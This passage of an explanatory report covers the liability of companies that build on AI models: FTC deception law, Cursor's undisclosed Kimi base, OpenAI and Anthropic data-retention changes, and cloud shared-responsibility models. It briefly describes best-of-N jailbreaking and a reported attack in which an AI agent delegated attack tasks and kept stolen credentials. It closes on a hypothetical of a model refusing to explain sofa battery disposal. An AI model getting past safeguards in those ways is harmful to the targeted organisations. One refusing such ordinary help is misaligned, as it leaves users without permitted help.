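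In its last footnote, the court limited its holding to section 12, because the FTC had not found Pay'n Save liable under section 5 directly. When the court decided the case, section 12 covered food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. Congress added services in 1994, so an advertisement for an AI service may fall under section 12 too. The court also called it settled that an advertiser can violate the law without intending to deceive. But a deployer facing a case under section 5 alone could still argue that the court left open whether a company that only repeats a claim is liable.

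Innocence did affect the remedy. The FTC's order restricted Pay'n Save's advertising of any diet remedy, and the court narrowed it to Porter & Dietsch's products because one uncritical mistake did not suggest that the chain would deceive people about other brands. Innocence also matters for refunds. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency's main way to get refunds for deception that breaks no specific rule requires proof that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A deployer that honestly repeated its supplier's claim is therefore more likely to face an order to stop than an order to pay refunds, which leaves its customers to bring their own claims for misrepresentation.

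Congress sometimes protects the retailer. In *The Fair v. Federal Trade Commission* (1960), the Seventh Circuit sided with a department store over faulty labels on furs. The fur-labelling statute protected a retailer that relied in good faith on its supplier's guaranty, because the supplier was in the best position to know what the furs were. The court found no duty to check the labels for errors. A model provider is often in the best position to know about its model, but section 12 has no such defence. A written assurance from the provider helps a deployer show that it had a reasonable basis for a claim, but the deployer may still face an order if the claim is false.

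The FTC can also pursue the supplier. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear made partly of cotton in boxes with labels such as "natural wool". Shopkeepers generally knew what the labels meant, but shoppers did not, and the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the manufacturer. A model provider that gives deployers false marketing material to pass on could face a similar order.

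### The FTC's guidance and its 2026 inquiries

In January 2024, FTC staff published a post about "model-as-a-service" companies, which sell other businesses access to models for uses such as customer-service chatbots. The staff warned these companies that they must keep their promises about data wherever they make them, whether in website terms, promotional material or an online marketplace. Leaving out a fact that would affect a purchase can be as unlawful as a false statement. The staff gave the example of an app developer that promised not to apply facial recognition to users' photos unless they switched it on, but didn't mention that this was true only in some places. They also noted that the agency had made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. A deployer could lose the model its product runs on if its provider received such an order.

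In a second post, from February 2024, FTC staff discussed companies that quietly rewrite their terms to allow new uses of data. The staff said a business that collects data under one set of privacy promises cannot unilaterally drop them later. They cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, and a 2023 case against a genetic-testing company. Both companies had changed their privacy policies to share data they already held with more third parties, without properly telling the people concerned or getting their consent.

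A model provider may be free to change its data terms on 30 days' notice, but under this reasoning a deployer could not safely copy the new terms into its own privacy policy and apply them to messages it has already collected. The deployer would have to get its customers' consent, keep those messages from the provider, or change providers.

These posts are staff guidance and don't bind a court. Both predate the change of government in 2025, and the FTC took down several other AI posts from that period later that year. But the February post was still on its website in May 2026, and the January post was still there in July. The statute and older cases behind them would apply even if the FTC removed these posts too.

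The FTC has since begun to examine the model providers themselves. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026, and in October a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas for the news site Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Curi's source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought marketing materials, privacy policies, and records of security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

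A subpoena is a way to gather evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. But many deployers base their statements on model providers' marketing and privacy policies. If the FTC concluded that one of those documents was misleading, every deployer that had repeated it would need to correct its own statements, and any that didn't could no longer claim they were unaware of the problem.

### Cursor's Composer 2

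On 19 March 2026 the American coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and reported a score of 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for its previous model. It credited the gains to "our first continued pretraining run". It did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for others to download and adapt.

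A specialist might have suspected as much. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and a company can "continue" it only with an existing model. But Cursor had released earlier Composer models, so even a reader who noticed the word could have assumed that Cursor had started from one of those.

A developer who posts as Fynn found the answer within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests, and saw that they specified a model named "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". "Rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. VentureBeat reported that Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The discovery therefore depended on an oversight. If Cursor had hidden the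 request or given the model a neutral name, outsiders would have needed technical tests of the model's identity, which are less conclusive.

Cursor admitted the connection by the next day, in posts that appear in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. He said the rest went to Cursor's own training, which was why the two models' test results were very different. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, conceded that it "was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to fix this for the next model.

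If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base. That is good evidence that Cursor did more than relabel Kimi. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about disclosure, because computing power doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from each company. Cursor picked Kimi for what it could already do. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes testing candidate bases on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how well they kept track of a program's state, and also considering how efficiently each would run. A base's weaknesses can carry over along with its strengths, and a buyer who doesn't know the base cannot look up its known problems.

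Cursor later became more open about its use of Kimi K2.5. The technical report names the model, as does Rush's post on Cursor's site, *A technical report on Composer 2*, which also thanks the team behind Kimi. In April the original launch post linked to the technical report but still did not mention Kimi. Cursor also used Kimi K2.5 as the base for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

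### The dispute over the licence

Moonshot lets companies use Kimi K2.5 commercially, but its licence sets a condition for large ones. According to a clause copied by a commenter in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, if a product built on the model has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month, its seller must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" on the product's user interface. Moonshot AI's official licence for a related model has the same wording with the name "Kimi K2". Çelebi reports that Cursor's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year, which is about $167 million a month, or about eight times the licence's revenue threshold.

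Robinson replied that Cursor was following the licence through its agreement with the model's host. Moonshot backed this up in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), that congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

A company that owns a model can license it on different terms to different customers, so the agreement with Fireworks may have replaced the duty to display the name. Neither company's statement makes clear whether it did. The K2.5 clause quoted in the forum has no exception for models used through a host. The licence for a later model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, does exempt use through "certified inference partners". This fits Cursor's account, since it shows that Moonshot was willing to make such an exception, but it could equally mean that Moonshot saw a gap in the old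 wording. The question has little practical importance now, because the right to enforce the clause belongs to Moonshot, which has publicly approved of what Cursor did.

Moonshot's approval can waive its own right to be named on the screen, but it doesn't settle whether Cursor's customers needed to know whose model they were using.

Under the licences, Cursor could also recover little from Moonshot if something in Kimi causes harm, because Moonshot supplies its downloadable models "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage. The agreement with Fireworks may give Cursor more protection.

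### When a model's origin matters to a buyer

The closest precedent is *FTC v. Royal Milling* (1933), which involved several companies that had "Milling" or similar words in their names but did not grind wheat. They bought flour from real mills, then blended and packed it. The Supreme Court agreed with the FTC that the names misled buyers, because many preferred to buy from the company that ground the wheat and were entitled to that preference even if the blended flour was just as good. The Court let the companies keep their names because adding words such as "not grinders of wheat" could cure the deception.

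By that reasoning, a deployer cannot defend a false claim to have trained its own model by showing that the product works well. But the FTC could prove that flour buyers had a preference. Shoppers buy supermarket biscuits without supposing that the supermarket owns a bakery, and many software buyers may think the same way about models. A programmer who wants cheap, working code can judge Composer 2 by trying it, and probably cares more about the price and test results than about the base model.

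For other buyers, the base model could be decisive. A defence contractor or a bank may have rules against Chinese technology, and VentureBeat notes that government and business customers increasingly care where a model comes from. Using a Chinese model doesn't necessarily send customers' code to China, since a host elsewhere can run it. But these buyers might still worry about flaws or hidden behaviour from the original training, or have a policy that forbids the model wherever it runs. The deployer can explain why a risk is small only if the customer knows the risk exists.

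The AI's origin also matters when its supplier could cut the deployer off. In August 2023 an investment bank asked Presto whether it could keep serving its largest voice customer if Hi Auto ended their relationship. A restaurant chain would have had good reason to ask the same question. The danger is smaller with Kimi because Moonshot has already released the model for download and cannot retrieve the copies.

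Investors have another reason to care, because they may be paying for technology the company doesn't own. An asset manager told Presto in December 2022 that it needed to be "front and center" about having no patented technology and only one commercial deployment of Presto Voice. But disclosure doesn't always drive investors away. In April 2026, a month after Cursor's admission, SpaceX got the right to buy the company for $60 billion, about twice its earlier valuation. SpaceX knew about Kimi by then, and Cursor was starting to train models from scratch, so the price doesn't show what an uninformed investor would have thought.

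A deception case over Cursor's launch post would be harder to win than the one against Presto. Cursor had done much of the training itself, so it had some basis for calling Composer 2 its own model, and it corrected the omission within about a day. Presto took nearly two years to make its correction, and did so only after an investigation began. The FTC would have to argue that "our first continued pretraining run" was a half-truth, and then show that the omission was likely to affect customers' choices. It could probably find some customers with a policy against Chinese models, but would have more trouble showing that ordinary subscribers cared.

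A buyer that does care about the model's origin can make such a case much easier by asking, before it signs, which company trained the base model and which runs it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so if the deployer answers falsely, the FTC will presume that the origin mattered. The buyer should also ask for notice of any change, because the deployer may later switch models.

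## Promised deletion that stopped: OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

A promise about data can become false even if the deployer keeps the same supplier, model and settings. On 13 May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep records that it would normally have deleted, so any deployer's promise to its customers that those records would be deleted became false. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping 30 days of prompts and outputs from its most capable models, even for customers with existing agreements that it would keep nothing.

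### The order against OpenAI

The New York Times and other plaintiffs had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of Times content to train its models. They wanted the models' output logs as possible evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy statute gave a right to it. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that Wang thought it too early to decide whether the demand was proportionate. A few days later, she refused to reconsider the order.

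Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through its API, and OpenAI normally removes the inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment by OpenAI not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request.

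The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests under ZDR. OpenAI stores Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them. Requests under ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had no copy to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved on 9 October. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already set aside and, as Maatman and colleagues note, to keep preserving data for some accounts listed in an appendix. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI confirmed that it was storing data from April to September 2025. It limited access to a small legal and security team, and said it would not hand the data to the Times or anyone else "at this time". It gave no date for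 deleting the data.

### What the order did to a 30-day promise

Suppose the software company behind the furniture shop's assistant used OpenAI's API without ZDR, and its privacy notice read, "Our AI supplier deletes your messages after 30 days." OpenAI would probably have deleted a message sent on 1 April 2025 before the order arrived. A message sent on 20 April was due for deletion around 20 May, but by then the order required OpenAI to keep it. The 30-day delay probably explains why the preserved data begins in April, a month before the order.

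OpenAI had not broken its promise to the software company, which was to remove API inputs and outputs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". The software company left that exception out of its notice, so it promised the shop more than it had been promised by OpenAI. A higher liability cap would not have helped it recover any resulting loss from OpenAI, because OpenAI had committed no breach. If the software company had also warranted deletion in its contract with the shop, it breached that contract unless the contract excused failures caused by a supplier.

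OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June, 23 days after the order. A deployer that left its notice unchanged after that was repeating a claim it could easily have found to be false. The deployer could correct the notice, apply for ZDR or move to another model provider, but these steps helped only with later messages. If a shopper asked for deletion in June, the software company could erase its own copy but would have to admit that OpenAI might be keeping another.

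The shop would probably have struggled to prove that it lost money, because OpenAI kept the logs in restricted storage. But the FTC could still have acted on the misleading notice, and a customer with strict data rules might have ended its contract.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, because other courts may issue similar orders. Their advice applies to deployers too, because if someone sues the furniture shop's software supplier, a court can order the supplier to stop deleting its own logs. An unconditional promise to delete is therefore risky even for data on the deployer's own servers.

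### What zero data retention leaves out

ZDR would have protected the software company from the order. However, OpenAI has to approve each customer for ZDR, and some of its services store data even for customers that have it. Files, fine-tuning data and saved conversations, for example, stay until the customer deletes them. If a shopper uploads a photo of a damaged sofa, whether OpenAI keeps the photo can depend on which OpenAI service the software company used to send it.

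OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material. If the assistant calls a tool that another company runs, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the assistant sends it.

Anthropic's ZDR has exceptions too. Even before the 2026 change, Anthropic kept the results of its automated safety checks and could keep content for up to two years if it broke the usage policy. GitHub, whose Copilot product helps programmers write code, warns customers that its ZDR agreement with Anthropic doesn't cover some features still in testing. A deployer that advertises "zero retention" should therefore know which features its product uses, and check again when it adds one.

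Even the ordinary 30-day promise has a wider exception than the software company would have found in OpenAI's 2025 explanation. OpenAI's current developer documentation allows it to keep logs longer when the law requires it or when doing so is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm".

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is available to most customers. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would retain all prompts and outputs from both models for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The rule also applies to later models that Anthropic designates as "covered models" because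 of their capabilities.

Anthropic's rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already retained their data. It applied specifically to organisations with ZDR, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The court order, by contrast, had exempted OpenAI's ZDR customers.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analyst firm's advice to companies, describes the rule as overriding prior zero-retention agreements. In practice it did so for anyone who used the new models, but Anthropic left its older models under their existing terms. A customer with ZDR could not use Fable 5 until it turned on retention. Anthropic had declined to extend an old promise to a new product, but had not broken that promise. A deployer that had promised its own customers both "the latest Claude model" and "no retention" now had to give up one of them.

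Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and extortion using stolen data, where each step can look like ordinary programming work. A safety system that examines each request separately and then deletes it cannot detect the pattern.

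*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such an attack, which Anthropic described in September 2026. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords or similar credentials between sessions. Such attacks are a good reason for someone to keep a record of requests for a while, but they don't show that it has to be Anthropic, which later found an arrangement in which the customer keeps the record.

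### Who could read the data, and for how long

In June, Anthropic wrote that its employees could read a retained conversation only if its systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations with tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a log they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

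Anthropic later revised the article and loosened some of the limits. The revised version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, exempts from deletion anything that Anthropic's automated safety systems have flagged, whether or not an investigation follows. It now refers to "potential harm", without the word "serious", and only as an example of when human review can happen. It also no longer mentions the tools that prevent copying, although Anthropic may still use them.

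These changes matter because automated systems make mistakes. A shopper's message that a sofa delivery "blew up my weekend" is unlikely to be flagged, but among millions of messages some harmless ones will be, and Anthropic may then keep them for more than 30 days. Anthropic's descriptions also differ. *Covered Models*, which Anthropic has updated to include the models of November 2026, still describes the exception as covering data "subject to a safety investigation" and gives 30 days as a minimum. A careful deployer would base its promise on the broader exception and avoid giving 30 days as a firm maximum.

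### Where Amazon Bedrock keeps the data

Anthropic and AWS gave Bedrock customers conflicting accounts of where retained data would go. Anthropic wrote in June that retained data "stays in your AWS environment". On launch day, AWS told the same customers that once they opted into retention, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". To use Fable 5, a customer had to select a setting called "provider_data_share". According to AWS's documentation at the time, a customer who selected it was instructing AWS to retain data and share it with the model provider.

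This was a large change for Bedrock. With every earlier model, data had stayed inside AWS and had not reached the model provider, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Security analysts at Securosis objected that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker and become "a passthrough". Many companies had chosen Bedrock so that they could use Anthropic's models without giving Anthropic their data.

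AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers now choose a setting called "aws_review" for Fable 5 and its successors. Under this setting, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but Anthropic doesn't receive them. AWS still accepts the old setting but treats it as "aws_review". The change was in place by about the start of September, when AWS described it in its announcement of Fable 5.1, which the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE reposted as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

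AWS's account is the better evidence for both periods, since AWS runs the service and wrote the setting that its customers had to accept. In June, a deployer using Fable 5 on Bedrock agreed to let AWS send its data to Anthropic, and should have told its own customers so. Today the data stays with AWS. It is less clear whether AWS sent any data to Anthropic during the summer, because AWS says it does not support sharing "today".

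Anthropic's phrase "your AWS environment" could still mislead customers into thinking that they control the storage. Under the standard setting, AWS holds the copy and decides who reads it. AWS also reserves the right to review any request to these models, so a deployer on Bedrock cannot safely repeat Anthropic's statement that staff see only flagged conversations.

A promise about where data is stored can also fail. Bedrock customers can allow their requests to be processed in whichever of several regions has capacity, and AWS stores the retained copy in the region that processed the request. A deployer that promises to keep data in one country needs to check this setting as well as the retention setting.

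### How deployers rewrote their promises

When GitHub announced Fable 5 for Copilot in June, it prominently warned customers that, unlike every other Claude model in Copilot, this one required Anthropic to retain prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. GitHub left the model off for business customers until an administrator enabled it, and treated enabling it as acknowledging the retention. It also confirmed that the older Claude models remained under zero data retention.

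GitHub's notice was clear except that it said Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days without mentioning the exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties, although it linked to Anthropic's policy. The software company in the furniture example made the same mistake when it shortened OpenAI's promise.

When GitHub added Fable 5.1 in September, it no longer stated a retention period or promised deletion. It described retention as the default, because some large customers could get ZDR until the end of the year under a temporary exemption. GitHub told these customers to ask their account managers whether they qualified. So two companies using the same model in the same product could have different retention terms, and neither could tell from the public notice which terms the other had.

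Cursor gives its customers a broader promise and then qualifies it. Its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* tells customers who turn on Privacy Mode that Cursor has ZDR agreements with all its providers and that the providers "will not store or train on your data". The next sentences add that a provider may store prompts that trigger its abuse detectors, and that some models don't come with ZDR. Cursor labels those models or requires an administrator to enable them. The full paragraph is accurate, but a customer who copies only its opening into a contract makes a false promise.

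On Cursor's forum, rohlandj asked in *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* whether enabling Fable 5 would affect requests to other models, and was told that retention applied only to requests sent to Fable 5. A later answer in the thread explained that Anthropic sets the 30-day period and that Privacy Mode doesn't change it. The rule also applies to customers who use their own Anthropic account through Cursor.

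GitHub's notice is easier for customers to rely on because it names the model and the company that keeps the data. Cursor's wording needs fewer revisions when a provider releases another such model, but customers have to check the label on each model they use.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Reuters reported this on 10 June, a day after the launch, citing The Verge. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was selling the same model to customers through Copilot and its cloud service Foundry.

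It can be consistent for a company to sell a product that its own staff are not yet allowed to use, even though it looks bad. Microsoft's customers could decide for themselves whether to accept retention, and Microsoft was making the same decision about its own confidential material. The episode is still a warning to smaller deployers, because if Microsoft's lawyers needed time to work out what the policy meant, a software company with no lawyers probably needed more than a line in its release notes.

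### Customers object

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to companies adopting AI, who said many had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. The adviser also claimed that the industry "totally rejected" it, which is too strong, since GitHub and Cursor both offered the model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Palantir's, Alex Karp, who both had a commercial interest in the matter, warned in July that companies relying on leading AI labs risked giving away what they knew. They were mostly concerned about labs learning from customers' data, not about how long the labs store it.

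Anthropic acknowledged on 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. When another company begins to hold their data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Some also have rules about who may read legally privileged documents, confidential financial information or drug safety reports. A promise that only a few Anthropic employees would see such material did not solve that problem, because the rules might not permit any of them to see it.

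Anthropic also had a commercial reason to listen. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. By then OpenAI was using the issue to compete for customers.

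### OpenAI's offer and its limits

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) committed the company to offering ZDR for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system intended to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer stores its prompts and outputs on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated software examines them there. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

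OpenAI promised to tell customers early about changes and give them time to plan. But *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) points out that, under the developer documentation, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer with advance written notice. The documentation doesn't specify how far in advance.

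A customer that loses ZDR in this way may fall under either of two arrangements. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff don't read them unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI may impose where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep content that its software flags and have staff read it. A deployer could therefore lose ZDR for all its customers because of what one of them appears to be doing. The deployer should avoid promising ZDR for longer than the notice OpenAI has agreed to give, and should negotiate a notice period if it has none.

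### Anthropic moves the storage to its customers

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced on 1 September. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals and law firms. As with OpenAI's system, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while software looks for patterns of misuse. The software sends alerts to the customer, and Anthropic does not require its own staff to review the conversations.

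Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered ZDR on the new models to eligible customers. This exemption is of limited use to deployers because it covers only a customer's "own internal business applications". A bank could use it for its employees, but the software company could not use it for an assistant it sells to a furniture shop. A company that sells a product built on Claude may extend ZDR to its own eligible customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic, as GitHub apparently did. Anthropic can also modify or withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse.

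In late November Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, wrote that the change lets enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. These servers are cloud storage that the customers rent and control. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has moved there. The alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses. On Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the data stays within that company's systems. Microsoft Foundry did not yet support EFS when the beta launched.

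Some deployers were already advertising the benefits. In Anthropic's September announcement, Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, promised that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". Taken literally, this is too strong because the prompt must still reach the machine that runs the model. A safer promise would be that the companies running the model don't keep the data afterwards.

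EFS can also make false a deployer's promise that nobody keeps its customers' messages once the model has answered. Under ordinary ZDR, the deployer could promise this if it kept no logs itself. With EFS, it can still truthfully say that its model provider retains nothing, but the deployer keeps the messages in its own cloud account. It has to secure that copy, pay for the storage and delete it on time, and it would be responsible if someone stole it.

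The 30-day rule still applied by default in early December 2026, including to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released in November. Only eligible customers could use EFS, and a small software company might not qualify. GitHub's temporary exemption was due to expire at the end of the month, after which its eligible customers would need EFS to keep using Fable 5 and 5.1. Any that had promised ZDR to others therefore had a few weeks to set up EFS, switch to an older model or change the promise.

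### Comparing the court order with Anthropic's rule

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A court order in a copyright lawsuit | Anthropic's own safety policy |
| API customers affected | Those without ZDR | Those with ZDR who wanted the new models |
| Notice | OpenAI published its explanation 23 days after the order | The rule applied from the day the models came out |
| Opt-in | None | Customers with ZDR had to turn retention on |
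| Existing messages | OpenAI kept those it had not yet deleted | No change, unless a deployer sent them to a new model |
| Who had to act | The deployer had to correct its statements and could seek ZDR | The deployer had to choose a model, change its settings and correct its statements |

The opt-in makes the biggest difference to who is at fault. A deployer that promised 30-day deletion in January 2025 had good grounds for the promise, which a court later made false. But if a deployer promised ZDR and then turned on Fable 5, its own choice made the promise false. It cannot plausibly blame its supplier, because the old models were still available and it had to accept retention before using the new one.

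Each company in the chain also used the opt-in to record the next company's consent. AWS treats the setting as the customer's explicit instruction to retain data, and GitHub treats enabling the model as acknowledgement. These records protect AWS and GitHub if a customer complains later. The furniture shop and its shoppers gave no such consent unless the software company asked them. In Europe, data-protection law may require the software company to tell the shop that another company now holds personal data.

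The person at the software company who changes the setting may never have read the contract with the shop. When Fable 5 launched, one short command could turn on data sharing for a Bedrock account. The company can prevent this with a sample rule from AWS that stops anyone in an organisation from choosing any setting except zero retention. With that rule in place, requests to Fable 5 fail with an error, which is inconvenient but keeps the company's promise to the shop.

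The table's entry on existing messages also needs careful reading, because if the software company switches a long-running conversation to Fable 5, its assistant may resend months of old messages. Shoppers wrote those messages when the company's notice promised no retention. The FTC staff's warning about applying new data terms to old data would be relevant, even though Anthropic changed nothing about its older models.

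A court could also order Anthropic to preserve the data it stores for 30 days under its safety policy, and Anthropic's exception for legal duties would allow it to keep that data for as long as the court required. EFS reduces that risk at Anthropic by moving the records to the deployer, but a plaintiff could then ask the court to order the deployer to preserve them.

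## Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic: shared responsibility in the cloud

When a wrong setting exposes a customer's data, the cloud company and the customer can each argue that the other should have checked it. Cloud companies try to settle this in advance with a shared responsibility model, a published division of tasks between the provider and its customer. This approach predates today's AI products and works best when only two companies are involved. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office software, often involves a third, because some of its answers come from Anthropic's Claude models.

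### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" it

Under Amazon Web Services' *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS looks after the buildings, the machines and the virtualisation layer, the software that lets many customers share one machine. The customer looks after the operating system on its rented server, including security updates, as well as its own applications and firewall settings.

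The provider takes on more responsibility when the customer buys a more complete service. If the furniture shop's software supplier keeps its chat logs in S3, Amazon's file-storage service, AWS maintains the operating system too, but the supplier still decides who can read the files. With finished software such as web-based email, the provider also runs the application, and the customer manages only its accounts, its permissions and the data it puts in. A customer that moves towards finished software has less work but also less control, since it no longer has to install updates and usually can't refuse them.

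### Capital One's fine

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on about 106 million people from storage that the American bank Capital One rented from AWS. Thompson had found a misconfigured firewall that would forward an outsider's request to an internal AWS service, which gives temporary credentials to programs on a customer's server. The service returned the firewall's credentials, and Capital One had allowed the firewall to read the files.

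Under Amazon's division of tasks, Capital One was responsible for the permissions and for the firewall, which it had misconfigured. Amazon maintained that its own systems had worked as designed. Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, thought Amazon shared the blame and asked the FTC to investigate why Amazon had not protected the credentials service against a well-known type of attack. A few weeks later, AWS released a better-protected version of the service, a change Capital One could not have made itself.

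The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, did not need to settle that argument, because federal security standards make a bank responsible for assessing its risks, fixing weaknesses and overseeing its suppliers. Amazon's published shared responsibility model could not release Capital One from those duties. In August 2020 the OCC fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major operations to the cloud, and for being slow to fix the weaknesses. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action by its customers against it and Amazon.

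The OCC penalised Capital One for its own mistakes, so the case did not address what happens when the supplier is at fault. If AWS employees had left the files open, the OCC would have had to show that Capital One chose or supervised AWS badly. The bank might then have used the division of tasks in its defence, as evidence of what it could reasonably have controlled.

### Dividing the work on an AI product

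Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model has three layers. The lowest is the AI platform, which includes the machines, the model, its training data and a safety system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The middle layer is the application, meaning the product around the model, with its connections to other data and its own safety system. The top layer is usage, which covers staff training, rules on acceptable use, and who gets access.

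The customer's share of this work depends on what it buys. A company that runs its own model on rented Microsoft machines has work to do in all three layers. If a company uses a model through Microsoft's platform, Microsoft handles most of the lowest layer and the company designs the application. A company that buys Copilot gets the platform and the application from Microsoft and is mainly responsible for usage. Microsoft recommends that organisations new to AI start with finished products like Copilot, partly because Microsoft then does more of the work.

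The software company in the furniture example builds on a platform, so it is responsible for the application layer. But Microsoft divides the tasks between itself and "the customer", with no separate role for the furniture shop or for a model provider such as Anthropic.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses more roles in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). The matrix assigns 243 security and governance objectives to cloud companies, model providers, companies that connect models to other services, application companies and customers. It fits the furniture assistant better because the software company can find its role and look up the matching tasks. But the matrix marks many tasks as shared, and two companies that share a task can each assume that the other is doing it.

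Neither scheme clearly assigns responsibility for the consequences of a model update. Microsoft treats the model's design as part of the platform, and the matrix includes general controls for managing changes. But neither specifies who has to retest a software company's assistant after an update, who pays if the answers get worse, or how long the old version will stay available.

Responsibility for refusals is harder to assign, because these schemes grew out of security and a refusal isn't a security failure. Suppose a shopper asks how to dispose of the battery in a reclining sofa, and the model declines to discuss batteries. The model provider may consider this a working safeguard, while the software company considers it a fault. The software company can try different instructions, but it cannot retrain the model.

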